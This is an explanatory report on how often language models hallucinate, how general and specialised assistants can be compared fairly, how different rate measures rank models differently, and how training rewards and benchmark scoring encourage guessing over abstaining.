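# Does design purpose affect how often language models hallucinate, and how can general and specialised assistants be compared fairly?

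## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean to design an assistant for a purpose?

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants built on such models, while other assistants serve a single field such as law, medicine, finance or programming. Both kinds sometimes state falsehoods as fact, and researchers call these statements hallucinations. Vendors of specialised assistants often claim that their products hallucinate less. Testing this claim requires careful measurement and a decision about what a phrase like "designed for law" means, because developers can adapt several parts of a system, and some adaptations leave the language model unchanged.

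Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, assembled more than 200 legal questions for testing research tools. One asks who wrote the opinion in Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure, a 1994 decision of the federal district court in Massachusetts. Suppose a lawyer asks a general chatbot and a legal research tool this question and gets two different names. The lawyer can't tell from the names alone why the answers differ. Perhaps the developers of the legal tool trained its model on more case law. Perhaps the tool runs on the same model as the chatbot but looked the case up in a database first. The vendor may have instructed the tool not to name a judge without a source. The answers could also differ by chance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong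 dates.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text doesn't label sentences as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains.

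A model trained this way spells correctly but often gets birthdays wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute the difference to patterns. The model can learn spelling because its regularities recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's date of birth, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text. It must still produce a token after the words "was born on", and the most likely continuations look like dates. The finished sentence reads as well as a true one would because the model has learned from thousands of similar sentences, but those contain no information about this person.

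Later stages of training partly counteract this tendency. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppresses the circuit, and the model answers. The model declined to answer about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, but when Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the features that normally accompany a known answer, it replied that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when a name is familiar enough to suppress the circuit but the model has learned nothing else about the person. The finding shows how a model can answer confidently without knowledge, though it concerns a single model that newer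 ones have long since replaced, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Hallucination, fabrication and abstention

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the source the model relies on.

A model's answer can be judged against the world or against a given document. To illustrate the first standard, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won it, so the statement is false regardless of which documents the model had. The second standard applies in an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), where the user supplies a text that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The year is right, but the text does not support it, so the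 answer fails a user who wants a faithful account of the text, perhaps to find its mistakes.

Liu and colleagues define hallucination formally. A tester splits a response *y* to a request *x* into a set of separate claims *C(y)*, names a reference that settles what is true, and adds a rule for cases where two sources conflict. A truth function *T* then labels each claim *c* true, false or unknown. The response contains a hallucination if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*. Under this definition, the tester must name the reference, which many tests leave unstated. The definition is narrower than the one above in one respect. If a summary adds a detail that the document neither states nor contradicts, the detail is labelled "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination. Research on summarisation has usually counted such additions, and a reader who relies on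 the summary has good reason to want them counted.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied, so conflict with facts about the world is not enough. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If the model names the Tokyo Games of 2021, the answer is wrong, because Paris has hosted the Games since, but it is not a hallucination under this definition, because it agrees with the training data. The distinction has some use for developers, since abstention prevents unsupported guesses, while fresh documents correct outdated facts. It works badly for comparing commercial assistants, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and an outdated rule of law misleads a client whether or not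 it was once correct. This report therefore counts an outdated answer as a hallucination if the model presents it as current.

Researchers also distinguish "intrinsic" from "extrinsic" hallucination, but they define the terms inconsistently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) defines extrinsic hallucination as output that neither the supplied source nor an outside knowledge base can verify, while Bang and colleagues define it as output inconsistent with the training data. "False about the world" and "unsupported by the document" are longer but less ambiguous.

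In legal research, both standards apply to the same answer. Magesh and colleagues call a response hallucinated if it contains incorrect information or cites a source that does not support the claim. One of their hypothetical answers correctly states that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police interrogation that does not support the claim. They would class the same answer without a citation as incomplete, because it contains no false claim about a source.

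A fabrication is a hallucination in which the thing stated does not exist, such as an invented case, article or figure. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, DeepSeek invented "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In the Murakami answer, the novelist and the prize are both real and only the connection between them is false. Many hallucinations likewise involve no fabrication, and sales claims sometimes depend on this distinction. A Thomson Reuters executive, in an interview that Magesh and colleagues cite, appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis has advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that Magesh and colleagues think can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A real document may still contradict the sentence it is supposed to support. They consider such errors potentially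 more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer who searches for an invented case will fail to find it, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it has been misused.

An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, also accept expressions of high uncertainty and replies that point out a fault in the question as abstentions. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, describes a spectrum that includes partial abstention, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Such a guess is not presented as fact, but a grader who ignores the hedge and marks only the guess can count it as a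 hallucination.

Replies that miss the question are also hard to classify. The survey treats ignoring a question as a failure to follow instructions, while Magesh and colleagues count irrelevant answers as refusals. Either rule works if the tester chooses it in advance and applies it to every system. An assistant can avoid hallucinating without being useful, for example by replying "I don't know" to every question.

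### Where purpose enters a system

Design purpose is the use a system is built for, as reflected in its training data, training rewards, instructions and tools. A developer or vendor can adapt an assistant to a field at seven layers. Four change the model's weights through training, and the other three change what surrounds a finished model.

The developer first chooses the pretraining data, deciding how much case law, medical literature, computer code and ordinary web text to include. Pretraining gives the model's weights their first useful values. Few vendors of specialist products pretrain their own models, because of the cost.

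Further training on a field's texts still teaches a model to predict the next token, but on a narrower collection, and it adjusts the model's existing weights. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, mention the well-known medical examples Meditron and Med42, openly released models that their developers trained on large biomedical collections. A model trained further for one field is a specialised model, and the model it started from is its base model.

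Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, whereas training on a field's texts can use millions of pages that nobody has selected individually. A fine-tuning set typically pairs requests with the responses the developer wants, such as a clinical question with a physician's answer. The set may or may not include questions the model should abstain from answering. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, even when it adds little new information about the field.

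The reward in reinforcement learning is the fourth way a developer's purpose can affect a model's weights. The model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers choose what to reward according to the assistant's purpose. One might reward code that passes its tests, another might reward legal answers with checkable citations, and a third might reward whatever users of a general chatbot prefer. Two models previously trained on the same text can behave differently after this stage.

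A system prompt is a set of instructions that an assistant's operator places before the user's words in every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It may assign a role ("you assist tax lawyers"), require citations or allow the model to decline to answer. The model processes the prompt as additional text and its weights don't change, so removing the prompt restores the general model.

Retrieval means finding documents and giving them to the model before it answers. If a user asks what year Brown v. Board of Education was decided, the software searches a legal database for the case and gives the model the results along with the question. The model then writes its answer using both. Without retrieval or web search, the model answers closed-book, from its weights alone. Magesh and colleagues compare the two conditions to open-book and closed-book exams. The search component may contain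 its own trained model, but retrieval does not change the weights of the model that writes the answer.

The remaining design choices are product settings: how many documents the search passes on, how random the choice of each token is, how long answers may run, and what checks an answer must pass before the user sees it. Casetext, a legal technology company that Thomson Reuters later bought, said that its controls limited its assistant to answering from known, reliable sources or not answering at all. A vendor can make this kind of decision about abstention without any training. Product settings don't change the model's weights, except when a vendor replaces the underlying model, which changes every weight even though the product keeps its name.

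A "legal AI" may therefore differ from a general assistant in only one of these layers. Connecting a case-law database to a general model, with no other changes, produces a legal research tool whose model has had no additional legal training. Commercial products come close to this. Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's research assistant appeared to rely on GPT-4, OpenAI's general model. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* introduced more than 20 connectors to outside systems, including case-law collections, and 12 plugins that package instructions for particular kinds of legal work. Both run on Claude Opus 4.7, a general model. Installing a plugin changes what the assistant is for without changing the model's weights.

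The question whether purpose affects hallucination accordingly splits into several, and the answer to one need not hold for the next.

| Layer in which two assistants differ | Does it change the weights? | What comparing the two would show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Yes | Whether the original mix of texts matters |
| Further training on a field's texts | Yes | Whether more exposure to the field matters |
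| Fine-tuning examples | Yes | Whether chosen sample responses matter |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Yes | Whether it matters which answers earn a high score |
| System prompt | No | Whether standing instructions matter |
| Retrieval | No | Whether access to documents matters |
| Product settings | No, unless the vendor swaps the model | Whether limits, checks and randomness matter |

The lawyer who got two names for one judge is probably seeing the effect of differences in several rows. If the research tool answers many such questions correctly, she has a good reason to use it for them, but she still does not know whether its accuracy comes from the model or the database.

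## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

A tester measures how often an assistant hallucinates by asking it a set of questions, sorting the responses and dividing the number of hallucinated ones by some total. Testers use several different totals, and which of two assistants looks more reliable can depend on the total used. The calculation is simplest for short questions with a single right answer, where each response is correct, wrong (counted as a hallucination) or an abstention.

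### Four measures applied to one test

Suppose a tester puts the same 100 tax questions to a general assistant and a specialist one. The general assistant answers 60 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstains on 15. The specialist answers 25 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and abstains on 60. In the formulas below, *c* is the number of correct answers, *w* the number of wrong answers and *a* the number of abstentions.

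| Measure | Formula | General assistant | Specialist | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all questions | *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*) | 25/100 = 25% | 15/100 = 15% | Specialist |
| Wrong answers over attempted questions | *w* / (*c* + *w*) | 25/85 = 29% | 15/40 = 38% | General assistant |
| Wrong answers over non-correct responses | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 25/40 = 63% | 15/75 = 20% | Specialist |
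| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / (*c* + *w* + *a*) | +35 | +10 | General assistant |

Using the same 200 responses and correct arithmetic, the specialist's vendor could advertise a hallucination rate of 20% against the general assistant's 63%, and the general assistant's developer could reply with 29% against the specialist's 38%.

The rate over all questions is the chance that someone who asks a question gets a false answer. It equals the share of questions the assistant attempts multiplied by the share of those attempts that are wrong. For the specialist this is 40% × 37.5% = 15%, and for the general assistant 85% × 29.4% = 25%. Although the specialist's answers are wrong more often, its rate over all questions is lower because it attempts fewer than half as many. For a lawyer who already has an answer on her screen, the relevant rate is the one over attempted questions, since the specialist's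 abstentions on other questions don't make this answer more trustworthy.

Testers use the rate over non-correct responses to estimate how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but this rate can rise when an assistant improves. If the general assistant's developer teaches it the answers to 10 of the 15 questions on which it abstained, it will give 70 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, and abstain 5 times. Users get as many false answers as before, but the rate rises from 63% to 83% because the number of non-correct responses has fallen from 40 to 30. The measure also covers different questions for each assistant. The general assistant failed to answer 40 questions correctly and the specialist 75, and the general assistant's 40 are probably harder on average.

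The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. In tax law, a wrong answer may do far more harm than that. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, the general assistant scores 60 − 25*k* and the specialist scores 25 − 15*k*, so the specialist scores higher once *k* exceeds 3.5. But when *k* is 3.5, both score −27.5, and a user would be better off with an assistant that always abstained and scored zero. With these figures, no penalty makes the specialist a better choice than both the general assistant and one that always abstains.

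If two assistants give the same number of correct answers, all four measures rank them in the same order. The rankings differ when one assistant answers more questions correctly and the other abstains more, which is likely when comparing a large general model with a cautious specialist product.

### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a public test and reports each model's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate over non-correct responses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then discarded or rewrote ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract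 law?" has many right answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough.

Models answer closed-book. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "25" as partially correct, because it is accurate but less precise than requested, and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model responds that it isn't certain of the value without checking a source, the response counts as not attempted.

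With *p* for partially correct answers, the test's hallucination rate is

*w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*)

and its net score is 100 × (*c* − *w*) / (*c* + *p* + *w* + *a*). A partially correct answer therefore earns nothing and costs nothing, just like an abstention. It also lowers the hallucination rate as an abstention would, because it adds to the total but not to the wrong answers. This matters if near misses are common. Had the grader in the tax example passed 10 of the specialist's 15 wrong answers as partially correct, the specialist's rate would have dropped from 20% to 7%.

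HZI's *Score Calculation*, from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, gives an idea of how large such effects can be. It reports on a test of 57 models using 200 species names that the researchers had made up. The models' hallucination rates ranged from about 0% to 65% of prompts when the researchers counted only moderate or extensive hallucinations, and from roughly 0.5% to 92% when they also counted limited answers as partial hallucinations.

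Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out in October 2026 with 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, then added new questions and corrected some of the rest. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Because the remaining questions are deliberately hard, a model that hallucinates on 20% of them may do so far less often on what people ordinarily ask.

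On 1 November 2026, a different model led each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% of non-correct responses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

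Readers can calculate the missing figures from these. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of all questions that a model got wrong, so Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22%. Since 32% of its responses were not correct, its rate over non-correct responses was about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. In every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Argon wasn't among the top three for net score, so it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Its 4% is impressive, but it didn't give a fully correct answer to at least half of the questions.

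Journalists can easily confuse these measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate because it had the top net score, although Argon's hallucination rate on the November leaderboard was less than half of Carbon's.

The results have improved quickly. When Jackson and colleagues first ran the test in 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates, measured as a share of non-correct responses, were 81% and 64%. Because the two models were equally accurate, this difference reflects how readily each one guessed. As a share of all questions, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% and Grok 4 to about 39%.

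### A model with a 1% hallucination rate

In September 2026, just before the change of version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The model comes from the Chinese group OpenBMB and has about one billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The next-lowest rate was 12%.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-1B had a net score of −1 and declined to answer the vast majority of the questions. A negative net score means more wrong answers than correct ones. Because the model's hallucination rate was 1%, its accuracy could be about 1% at most, even allowing for rounding. Out of 100 questions, it answered perhaps one wrongly and at most one correctly.

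A visitor to the download page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* asked why such a small model was beating the leading ones on this figure, and suggested that it might be almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. The developers, who had not advertised the figure, replied that a small model can get this result by often refusing to answer, and that the figure needs to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy.

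OpenBMB's slightly larger MiniCPM5-2B is more useful for comparison because it attempts enough questions for all the measures to be meaningful. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions, answered 8% correctly and had a net score of −12. The table compares it with Claude Fable 5.1 on the same version of the test. The remaining figures are calculated from the published ones.

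| Model (original version of the test) | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Wrong, of non-correct responses | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 24–26% | about 73% | +43 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 69% | 22% | −12 |

The small model has a lower rate over all questions and a much lower rate over non-correct responses. Its 22% is no worse than the record that xAI's much larger Grok 4.20 set earlier in the year, as reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. But more than two-thirds of the answers the small model gives are wrong.

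Artificial Analysis partly guards against this in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, by giving accuracy on AA-Omniscience twice the weight of the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would still get a third of the points available for this test.

### Claims, citations and whole responses

A single response, such as a legal memo or a summary of treatment options, may contain dozens of factual claims and several citations, so the tester has to decide what to count. The tester can split each response into claims and report the share that are false or unsupported, count citations instead, or report the share of whole responses that contain at least one hallucination. The formal definition by Liu and colleagues uses the last method.

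Longer responses have a higher rate when the tester counts whole responses, even if the model is no less careful. Let *q* be the chance that any one claim is wrong and *n* the number of claims in a response. If errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are right is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 2%, a response with one claim contains an error 2% of the time, a response with 10 claims 18% of the time, and a response with 30 claims 45% of the time.

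Real errors aren't independent. A model that mistakes one case for another may get the court, the year and the outcome wrong in the same paragraph. Such clustering concentrates errors in fewer responses, which lowers the per-response rate. In the extreme case, where every response is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the rate stays at 2% whatever the length. If instead no response contained more than one error, 20% of the 10-claim responses and 60% of the 30-claim responses would have one. The formula gives a useful estimate between these extremes, but a tester who has graded the individual claims should count the responses that contain errors instead.

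Differences in response length can reverse a comparison. Suppose a legal product writes memos with 30 claims each and gets 1% of the claims wrong, while a chatbot writes replies with 10 claims each and gets 2% wrong. Under the same formula, 26% of the memos contain an error but only 18% of the replies do, even though the legal product's error rate per claim is half the chatbot's. A similar effect may apply to models that reason at length before answering. In HalluHard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, more reasoning produced longer answers with more claims and therefore more room for error, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

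Counting claims also has a flaw, because padding a response with true statements lowers the rate. If a response makes ten claims and one is false, adding ten obvious truths halves the rate from 10% to 5%, but the reader is still misled by the false claim.

For citations, the tester must also choose what to check. HalluHard checked separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had an error rate of 7% on the first check and 29.5% on the second. A vendor who counts only fabricated sources could report the 7% and leave out most of the errors.

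In one study of programming, the ranking of models depended on whether hallucinations were counted by package mention or by response. Model-generated code sometimes calls for a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who registers the invented name can get malicious code onto the machine of anyone who installs it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave each of five models almost 40,000 programming prompts and checked the package names against the two main public registries. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five by package mention, with 5.02% of the packages it named not existing, but the lowest by response, at 2.15%.

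The main reason is that GPT-5.4-mini refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. A refusal names no packages, so it doesn't affect the rate per mention, but it counts as a response without a hallucination in the rate per response. Leaving the refusals out raises GPT-5.4-mini's per-response rate to about 3.1%, which moves it from lowest to third lowest. Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused only 1.3% of prompts, then has the lowest rate both per mention and per response.

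### What a report of a rate should state

Most of these problems disappear if the tester publishes the counts. Given the numbers of correct, partially correct and wrong answers and of abstentions, anyone can calculate all four measures and choose the one that suits their use. Churilov's report comes close to this standard: it gives rates per mention and per response, each model's refusal rate, the exact model versions and the dates of the run. A report should also state:

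- where the questions came from, and whether the tester selected them for being hard
- whether the assistant could search for documents, and whether the instructions allowed it to abstain
- whether the rate counts claims, citations or whole responses, and how many claims a typical response contained
- what counted as a hallucination, including how the grader treated partial answers, hedged guesses and real sources that don't support the claim
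- who or what did the grading, since graders make mistakes too.

Three sentences would cover most of it for the invented tax test: "We asked 100 short questions, chosen at random from those our clients sent last year. Web search was off, and abstaining was allowed. The specialist answered 25 correctly and 15 wrongly, and abstained on 60."

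## Why would training objectives change how often a model fabricates?

Two equally accurate models can differ in how readily they guess, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 did on AA-Omniscience. One likely cause is the training objective, the quantity that training is designed to raise or lower. In pretraining, this is the probability the model assigns to the next token in the training text. In reinforcement learning, it is the score an answer receives.

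Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, offer the most detailed theory of how training objectives lead to hallucination. They released it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that a pretrained model is bound to make certain errors, and that later training could remove these errors but often doesn't, because developers score a wrong answer no lower than no answer.

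### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues show that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones.

They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts *V* and errors *E*, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test: it passes a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

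err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text.

The factor of two arises because errors fill half the test. Each error is equally likely, so any one of them makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. If the model misjudges an error by giving it a probability above 1/|*E*|, that error is more than twice as common in the model's output as in the test. The model can also misjudge a valid text by giving it a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. Suppose the model puts as much total probability on such low-probability texts as the training text does. Valid texts can't take up much of that probability, because there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so errors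 take up the rest.

For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.3%, ignoring abstentions. If a model can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones for some group of people, it misclassifies half the test items, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100% for that group.

The pretraining objective matters because it affects δ. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict the training text very badly, so pretraining would soon change it. More generally, if a model puts too much or too little probability on the texts above the threshold, rescaling that probability improves its predictions. Pretraining therefore pushes δ towards zero, which makes the model better calibrated.

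For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, the share of statements in the training text whose fact appears only once. If the text contains 100 statements of birthdays, 20 about people mentioned once and 80 about ten celebrities mentioned eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%. The model should then give a wrong date for at least roughly 20% of birthday questions drawn in the same way. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how often the next item will be new. Here, the singleton rate estimates the share of questions that will be about people the text never mentioned.

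"Roughly" matters here, because the full theorem subtracts 2/|*E*|, δ and a term that shrinks slowly as the number of training examples *N* grows:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, the floor on the error rate is about 18% for 100 million training examples, 8% for one million, and zero for 10,000. The floor also depends on the number of possible wrong answers. Suppose a lawyer asks which of a court's eleven judges wrote an opinion. There are only ten wrong answers, so the 2/|*E*| term alone lowers the floor by 20 percentage points, and a singleton rate of 20% no longer guarantees any errors.

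The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and independent, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the training text contains mistakes or when facts can be phrased in several ways. The independence assumption is less plausible for professional knowledge, where one fact often gives a clue to another. Kalai and colleagues say that later empirical work largely confirms the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

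Kalai and colleagues also discuss invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations but which the singleton argument has trouble explaining. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on publishers' sites, in reference lists and on their authors' own pages, so by that argument models should rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may well be true, but then the singleton count doesn't explain the kind of fabrication that lawyers and researchers worry about most.

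### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The lower bound on hallucination applies to a calibrated model that has been pretrained but not trained further. The OpenAI preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. Such a system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, and later training can move a language model in the same direction.

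In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable for every model a computer can run. They list all such models and all possible inputs. For the first input, they define the truth as something other than the first model's output, for the second, something other than the second model's, and so on, so each model is wrong at least once.

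The two positions treat abstention differently, so they conflict less than they appear to. In the proof by Mohsin and colleagues, a model that replies "I don't know" fails if the stipulated truth is something else. In their related proof, about whether a computer program will ever stop running, the model can output only yes or no. These results rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that abstains when it can't answer. They also concern a truth constructed to make the models fail, so they give no estimate of how often a model fails on questions people ask. For comparing assistants, it is more useful to ask why models so often answer when they could abstain.

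### How grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model is 40% confident in an answer. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, so the model should guess, since guessing earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, guessing earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so the model should abstain, which still earns zero.

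If *p* is the chance of being right and *L* is the penalty for an error, the average score for a guess is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which gives the following thresholds.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average score for a guess at 40% confidence | Average score for a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.4 | +0.8 |
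| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, an error that the *Nature* version corrects. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, but most tests use no penalty. Of the ten popular benchmarks that the preprint examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

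Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, training methods and finished models by such scores, and so end up with models that guess. Their example is SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on it than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

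They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives percentages of all 4,326 questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
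| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than correct ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, the checked version scored higher than the unchecked one at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. At zero, they told the models to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding explicit scoring rules to existing benchmarks. They concede that users rarely state a penalty in conversation, so a model that does well under explicit rules may still misjudge what a user wants.

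The experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard, but the researchers didn't train any models, so it doesn't show that these scores cause developers to train models that hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so developers also respond to other pressures. Testing the causal claim requires training copies of one model under different objectives.

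### Rewarding abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. They took multiple-choice medical entrance exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset and added "I don't know" to the four options. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, while the reward for abstaining varied between runs. Training used about 8,000 questions and testing about 100.

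With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the reward for abstaining. The results in the table are percentages of all test questions. "Before training" means the original model, given the "I don't know" option and told to answer only if certain.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
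|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The models behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. When abstaining earned −0.5, the same as the average for a blind guess among four options, neither model abstained. When abstaining earned 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. It had been right on about 47% of questions when it had to answer them all, so answering everything would have earned about −0.06 per question. Qwen had been right on 67.5%, which would have earned 0.35, slightly more than always abstaining. The same reward can therefore make one model cautious but lead a less accurate one to abstain so often that it is useless.

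With a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 fewer correct ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, users gain nothing overall. If it does three times as much harm (a penalty of 3), the score per 100 questions rises from about −17 to +17.

This is causal evidence that a training reward changes the hallucination rate, since both versions had the same starting model, prompt and answer options. Even with only about 100 test questions, the fall in wrong answers from 27% to 10% of all questions is unlikely to be chance, but the fall from 29% to 18% of attempted questions could be. The models chose from listed options and could not invent a case or an article, so the experiment did not directly measure fabrication.

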